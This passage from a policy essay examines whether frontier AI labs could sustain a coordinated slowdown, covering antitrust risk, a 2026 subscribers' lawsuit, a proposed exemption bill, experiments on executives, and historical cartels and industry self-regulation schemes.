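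Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
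|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still limits another's output |
| The labs agree with each other to pause | High, because a court might condemn the agreement outright |

The features that help a pause last, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. The legal risk is therefore greatest for mechanisms that did well in experiments. A binding common minimum, for example, is an explicit agreement about how much each party will hold back, while a lab that waits 14 days on its own has not made an agreement.

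A good reason for an agreement may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that follows a failed test, since AI risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the labs. But a company's chief lawyer still has to consider the risk of years of litigation, claims by state attorneys general and triple damages.

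Suppose full cooperation earns each lab 12 extra units in a round, and a court might find that the slowdown had harmed each lab's customers by 10 units. Tripled damages would be 30 units, so a 40% chance of losing in court would cancel the gain. If the true chance were 20% but the lawyers thought it was 50%, they would block an agreement that was worth making. Lawyers have some reason to err toward caution, because people will blame them for a lawsuit but rarely for preventing a conversation between labs.

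### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

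The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public conduct and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the rival executives' endorsements as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The complaint presents this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption as proof that they went ahead anyway.

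The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement from the endorsements alone. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by competitors is not enough without facts suggesting that they agreed on it. The posts set no date or limit, so it is unclear what the companies would have agreed to. The employees' July statement, which the plaintiffs treat as the beginning of the coordination, asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government. In September, however, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work may have been entirely lawful, but it is more awkward for the companies because the plaintiffs can ask about private meetings.

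The case was days old when Huamani and Stan described it, and no court had ruled on the claims. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Even if they lose, the suit gives lawyers at every lab a reason to edit what their executives say about rivals. A published conditional commitment could look like an offer, and a rival's reply could look like an acceptance. A lab can reduce the risk by describing its restraint as its own decision, but rivals then learn less about what would lead the lab to continue that restraint.

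### How much talk the law prevents

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives an example of antitrust concerns limiting what labs discuss with each other. Chinese developers have used American models' answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation, which all the leading American labs would like to stop. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

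The labs have a common adversary here and little reason to cheat each other, so their failure to talk is decent evidence that the law discourages it. The law's effect is harder to judge when rivals would rather not talk anyway. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, though its contributors are not neutral about the problem, since they developed an early version of a proposed exemption. The International Center for Law & Economics points to another possible case, a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. Either antitrust concerns or ordinary trade secrecy may have kept unreleased models out.

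Uncertainty has grown since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies. In-house lawyers can approve a formal project after a long review, but they can't easily let researchers phone their counterparts at other labs whenever something looks wrong. Frequent informal calls are probably the closest labs could come to talking before every round.

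### The argument over an exemption

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law did not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks for legitimate purposes. Companies remained nervous, and in 2015 Congress passed a law that gave them explicit protection.

A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would do much the same for AI. Its sponsors are the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks. It would let labs share information about serious risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Labs could also agree to delay training or releasing models if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go.

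To use the exemption in court, a lab would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing these risks, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving other purposes. That could be difficult, since a delay can reduce risk and also protect a leading lab's position. The protection for sharing information wouldn't cover boycotts, so it would be little help to labs that wanted to punish a careless rival by jointly refusing to deal with it. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so unless the labs chose to publish their agreement, outsiders couldn't easily judge whether it served safety or profit.

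Proposals to exempt AI companies from antitrust law have met political resistance. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in this year's defence policy bill, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both safety regulation and exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The administration was still hostile in October, after the White House Accord. When companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, it called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin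 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The government has not ruled out every kind of cooperation, though. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official says enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

Many antitrust specialists think the labs don't need an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of unnamed experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies, perhaps through the letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert suggested that a standard-setting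 body could address safety within current law. These routes suit shared tests and incident reports better than a pause, where Felstead sees the greatest risk.

There are good reasons to distrust an exemption. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request a ruse, though it too proposes a way to structure safety talks. A slowdown could save the labs billions in computing costs and protect them from smaller challengers, whether or not it made anyone safer. The experiments can't settle this, because they mostly measure how well the people talking do, and Ostrom's groups had no customers whom an agreement could hurt. Talks that help labs keep a safety promise could help them keep prices high just as well, and outsiders would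 find it hard to tell which the labs had discussed.

Guidance would be quicker to issue than a law and easier to withdraw if companies abused it. But it wouldn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, so it couldn't have prevented the subscribers' suit. Felstead opposes a general exemption and thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies obeying it wouldn't be conspiring, and customers wouldn't have to trust private meetings. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

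For now, labs can safely make public statements, act alone and petition the government. They take a much bigger legal risk if they meet regularly in private to agree on limits, explain lapses and decide what to do about them. Such meetings are suspect under antitrust law for good reasons, but in experiments, free and repeated discussion did the most to get people to keep their promises.

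## Whether executives and firms behave like experimental subjects

Most subjects in the experiments so far were students or online workers who played for small sums and usually decided alone. The leaders of AI labs got their jobs by outdoing other people. They have made large decisions before, can call on lawyers and strategists, and answer to investors. A sceptic can argue that these differences remove the mistakes and generosity seen in experiments, so labs will behave more like textbook payoff maximisers than like the experimental subjects.

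The differences are real, but it's less clear that they make people more selfish and more accurate. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Managers in New Zealand misjudged what other managers believed, and managers of American telephone companies thought only 2.6 steps ahead on average. Researchers have also run experiments on executives and groups, and economists have studied how firms cooperate outside experiments.

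### Executives and officials in experiments

*The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) compared 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills with 126 students. Two players started with 10 units each. The first could send some or all of theirs to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player then chose how much to return. A selfish second player keeps everything, so a selfish first player who foresees this sends nothing. Each unit was worth ten times as much to the executives as to the students, and the executives earned about $65 on average.

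The executives were more trusting, sending 5.9 units on average compared with 4.0 for the students. They were also more trustworthy, as the first row of the table shows. In a second version of the game, the first player could threaten the second with a fine of 4 units for returning less than a stated amount.

| Share of the tripled money that second players returned | Executives | Students |
|---|---|---|
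| No fine available | 44% | 32% |
| Fine available, but first player didn't threaten it | 61% | 53% |
| First player threatened the fine | 33% | 35% |

Executives who threatened the fine earned 10.0 units on average, while those who didn't earned 16.5. Part of this gap arose because those who didn't threaten it had also sent more, but the threat still reduced returns after Fehr and List controlled for the amount sent. Greedier demands don't explain this effect, since executives asked for about two thirds of the money whether or not they made the threat. Even so, 61% of the executives and 79% of the students threatened the fine.

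This is a warning for labs that want to threaten each other with sanctions. But the fine in this game was too small to make a selfish player return more than 4 units, so it could offend players without forcing them to return much. A fine big enough to cancel the gain from free riding would be more effective, and a penalty that applied equally to every lab might cause less offence than a threat from one lab to another.

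The coffee executives were older and richer than the students, and more of them were men, so their jobs may not explain their behaviour. They also came from a single industry and mostly played at its annual conference, where they may have felt some loyalty to the others in the room. Still, it seems wrong to assume that running a company makes people selfish.

Experienced negotiators also refuse offers that would leave them better off than no deal. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014), 102 policy and business elites with an average of 21 years' experience played the ultimatum game and rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did. According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, the elites also made more equal offers to each other, apparently because they expected low ones to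 be rejected.

These negotiators may care more about fairness, or they may have learned at work that it helps to look hard to exploit. In either case, a lab that proposes a lopsided safety agreement is likely to be turned down. Experience doesn't necessarily make agreements rarer, though, since the people making the offers adjusted too.

Decision makers also differ from one another. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues tested people who negotiate and ratify treaties and found that the more patient ones were more likely to favour treaties with many members. If lab leaders are similar, the impatient ones may prefer an agreement among a few willing labs to long negotiations with every lab.

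Guillaume Fréchette reviewed 13 studies that compared professionals with students in standard laboratory experiments, and concluded that the two groups usually behaved in broadly the same way. Experience can also make a bias worse. Michael Haigh and John List found that professional traders in Chicago were more likely than students to turn down good investments because they checked too often for short-term losses.

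### Overconfident executives

The way companies choose their leaders may favour people who overrate their own judgement. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers for a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified overconfident chief executives by how long they held on to options in their own company's shares, and found that these executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition.

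Overconfidence could start a race that labs would avoid if they judged their chances accurately. Suppose four equally strong labs can either slow down and share a prize of 100 units equally, or race for the whole prize with a 30% chance that a disaster destroys it. Slowing down is worth 25 units to each lab, and racing is worth 0.25 × 0.7 × 100 = 17.5. But if each lab puts its own chance of winning at 40%, racing seems to be worth 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 28, so they all race. The four estimates can't all be right, because they add up to 160%, but no lab can see that from its own estimate alone.

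### Do groups decide differently?

A chief executive's colleagues might catch such errors. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter's review of experiments, *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), found that groups usually come closer than individuals to what standard theory predicts. Martin Kocher and Sutter had earlier found that groups of three learned faster than individuals in a game that rewards thinking one step further than everyone else.

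Groups can also be harder to cooperate with. Psychologists who pooled experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and similar games found that groups competed more with each other than individuals did. Members distrust the other group more, and they can justify taking advantage of it as loyalty to their own.

This would be bad for labs if they interacted only once, but in a repeated game groups may be better at seeing the gains from cooperation. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) compared pairs of people deciding together with individuals in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. The pairs cooperated less at first but soon cooperated more than the individuals. Their conversations showed that they expected the other pair to see these gains too. The pairs also planned to defect near the end, and they tended to start defecting a round earlier from one game to the next.

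The sceptic is therefore partly right that good advisers would make a lab less likely to be generous by accident. But the same advisers may tell the lab that a long agreement is worth more than a quick gain, and they may also tell it when to leave the agreement.

The pairs in these experiments shared their earnings equally, which makes them simpler than a company. A lab's safety and sales teams want different things, and its board may change its mind when an executive leaves. A lab could therefore be less consistent than one person, and its rivals have to predict who will win its internal arguments.

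### How long cartels last

Companies that fix prices face much the same problem as labs that want to slow down. Each gains if all of them hold back but could gain more by cheating, and no court will enforce the agreement. The price-fixing companies also have experienced executives, professional advice and a lot of money at stake.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. On average, the cartels had 7.4 members and lasted 8.1 years, which corresponds to about a 12% chance of breaking up each year. If a firm valued next year's profit at 90% of this year's, its continuation weight would be about 0.79, close to the 0.8 in many of the four-lab examples.

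Nearly 80% of these cartels ended when the authorities intervened. The members might not have stayed loyal otherwise, because authorities often learn about a cartel from a member that wants to leave. Shell, for example, asked the European Commission for leniency in March 2005, a month after members of a wax cartel met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices.

The sample probably makes cartels seem longer-lasting than they are, since the shortest-lived ones may never be noticed. *What Determines Cartel Success?*, an earlier survey by the same economists (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), covers many more studies, including some of legal cartels. Cartels in these studies lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted decades.

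Cheating caused fewer cartel collapses than the usual theory suggests. In case studies of 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than 10%. In larger surveys, "cheating and disagreement" account for between 24% and 59% of collapses, but these surveys don't separate the two.

American AI labs already worry about new competitors, and a safety slowdown gives outsiders an opening, much as a cartel gives them more reason to enter a market when it raises its price. During the vitamin B6 cartel, Chinese producers increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the members gave up the cartel the following year.

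### What cartels do about cheating

Cartels retaliate less than grim trigger would require. In about 80% of those in the 2010 study, members exchanged information to check on each other. A third had a rule for compensating members when sales didn't match the agreed shares. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold more than its share by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Only 19% of the cartels in the study retaliated against a member, for example with a price war.

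Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with compensation rules were less likely to break up from within, while cartels that retaliated were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the break-ups, since members who disagree about the terms are more likely both to punish each other and to leave. The data also show only whether a cartel ever punished anyone, not when. But a separate study by Suslow, described in the 2006 survey, found that cartels with penalties for their own members lasted longer. Companies may accept a penalty more easily if they have agreed to it beforehand, which is also the argument for having labs pay deposits.

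Labs could copy the compensation rule without paying each other money. If a lab had agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model for research but waited only 50, it could owe ten extra days of waiting on its next model. Its rivals would then have less reason to abandon their own waits over a small breach.

Cooperation also depends on patience. The international cartels were more likely to collapse when one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. General interest rates made no difference to them, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, by Levenstein and Suslow, found that American cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. The sceptic's point about investors can therefore count for or against cooperation. A lab with secure funding can protect future cooperation, while a lab that needs an impressive release to raise its next funding round may not be able to.

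Cartels are strong evidence that rival executives can keep an agreement going, but weak evidence that labs will want one. A price-fixer can see higher profits within months, while a lab that delays a model mostly sees lost revenue. The harm from a cartel also falls on its customers, so its members don't need to care about the public to cooperate.

### The sugar refiners' court

Fourteen American companies with nearly all of the country's capacity for refining cane sugar formed the Sugar Institute in December 1927. The Institute made rules about discounts, delivery, storage and credit to make it harder for a refiner to hide a price cut, but it didn't set prices directly. Its members' markup over cost more than doubled.

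The refiners met every week and investigated suspected cheating before responding to it. Levenstein and Suslow recount that the Institute worked like a court, where an accused company could defend itself. At one meeting, a refiner accused another of giving a secret discount by loading barges without charge, and the two argued over whether "free on board" included the loading. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale, but it turned out to reflect the seller's bookkeeping.

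When refiners did break the rules, the others usually ignored it or did the same. If one refiner cut its freight charges, its rivals cut theirs to the same level and left their other terms alone. This kept a dispute over freight from becoming a general price war. The system worked badly in the South, where several refiners broke many rules at once and one of their rivals threatened to have the whole code suspended there.

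Labs would have similar arguments over what counts as a pause. Matching a rival's violation would be more dangerous for them than it was for the refiners, since a lab that skips a safety test because a rival skipped one adds to the danger for everyone. Labs would also have to update their rules much faster. Sugar refining hardly changed during these years, yet the refiners kept having to close new loopholes.

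Outsiders benefited here too, as foreign refined sugar grew from less than 0.5% of American consumption to almost 15% in 1933. The Institute ended in 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled most of its practices illegal. A lab's lawyers could cite that ruling as a reason not to hold weekly meetings with rivals.

### Self-regulation with and without inspectors

The labs' proposals are closer to safety codes than to cartels. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The American chemical industry adopted a code, Responsible Care, in 1989.

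Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year, with no outside check required. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

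King and Lenox tracked the toxic emissions of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting chemicals by how dangerous they were and adjusting for each plant's size and type. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company before and after it joined or left. The industry as a whole did improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention to non-members.

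Companies with higher emissions than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. A careless company gets the most from a good collective reputation, especially if outsiders can't tell it apart from the rest. According to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the main problems of self-regulation include careless companies joining, members making little effort, and other companies benefiting without joining.

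Responsible Care may still have achieved something, because emissions are only one part of safety. They don't show whether a plant had become less likely to have a rare disaster, which would be the closer parallel to AI. But the result should worry anyone who expects much from the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. Its signatories have at least agreed to hire outside auditors, which Responsible Care didn't require at the time.

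According to a later article, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, members of more successful programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation and have somewhere to negotiate new rules, and outsiders often check their compliance.

American nuclear operators had most of this. The private inspectorate they set up after Three Mile Island, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sends teams of experts, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. It shares the ratings with the companies' chief executives, who can see how they compare with their peers. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money. If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can turn to the government. King and Lenox report that it had twice shown its assessments to the federal regulator,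 which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The operators had a strong reason to accept this, since an accident at any plant could have closed all of them. They also mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to the company that had inspected it. AI labs are also exposed to each other's accidents to some extent, but they compete for the same customers. Embedded evaluators could inspect the labs, but no regulator can shut down an unsafe model, and no insurer charges a lab more when an evaluator finds a problem.

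### Experimental types and real forests

None of these cases directly tests whether people's choices in an experiment predict how they cooperate outside it. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2010 with 49 groups that managed shared forests in Ethiopia. They used an experiment to identify the conditional cooperators in each group, and found that groups with more of them had healthier forests, with more young trees that could grow into valuable timber.

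Patrols were an important part of the explanation. Conditional cooperators spent more time guarding the forest against people who cut too much, even though this took time away from their own work. The same preference that makes people reduce their contributions in an anonymous game can therefore lead them to protect cooperation when they have a way to stop free riders.

Rustagi and colleagues didn't assign people to groups at random, so a well-managed forest might also have made its users more cooperative. Still, the result suggests that the experiments reveal something about real decisions. The equivalent for labs would be executives willing to pay for inspections, and nobody has measured how many there are.

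### How closely AI labs resemble these cases

| | Members | Could they see cheating? | Pace of change | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International cartels | 7 on average | Partly, through shared sales data | Mostly established products | Indefinite, unless caught |
| Sugar Institute | 14 | Often, through reports and investigators | Very slow | Indefinite |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 | Rarely, since members assessed themselves | Established industry | Indefinite |
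| Nuclear operators | Dozens | Usually, through inspections | Slow | Decades |
| Ethiopian forest groups | Small local groups | Often, through patrols | Slow | Decades |
| Frontier AI labs | About five | Only partly, through a few evaluators | Very fast | Possibly a few generations of models |

The small number of frontier labs is probably not a large advantage for cooperation. Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members made no clear difference to how long cartels lasted. The visibility of members' conduct seems more important, and labs could improve it by giving evaluators more access.

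Fast growth can make cooperation easier. If every payoff in the four-lab game grew by half each round, a lab that defected would lose more in later rounds than it gained now, so grim trigger would sustain cooperation with a δ of one third instead of one half. But this assumes that growth continues and the same few labs remain in the game.

A single round with unusually high stakes has the opposite effect. At δ = 0.8, all the later rounds together are worth four ordinary rounds, so a lab will defect if it thinks the present round is worth more than four. A lab might believe this about a model that could automate most AI research. If its rivals see that round coming, they have less reason to cooperate in the rounds before it. Sugar refiners and forest users faced no comparable round, so we can't infer from their records how labs would behave as one approached.
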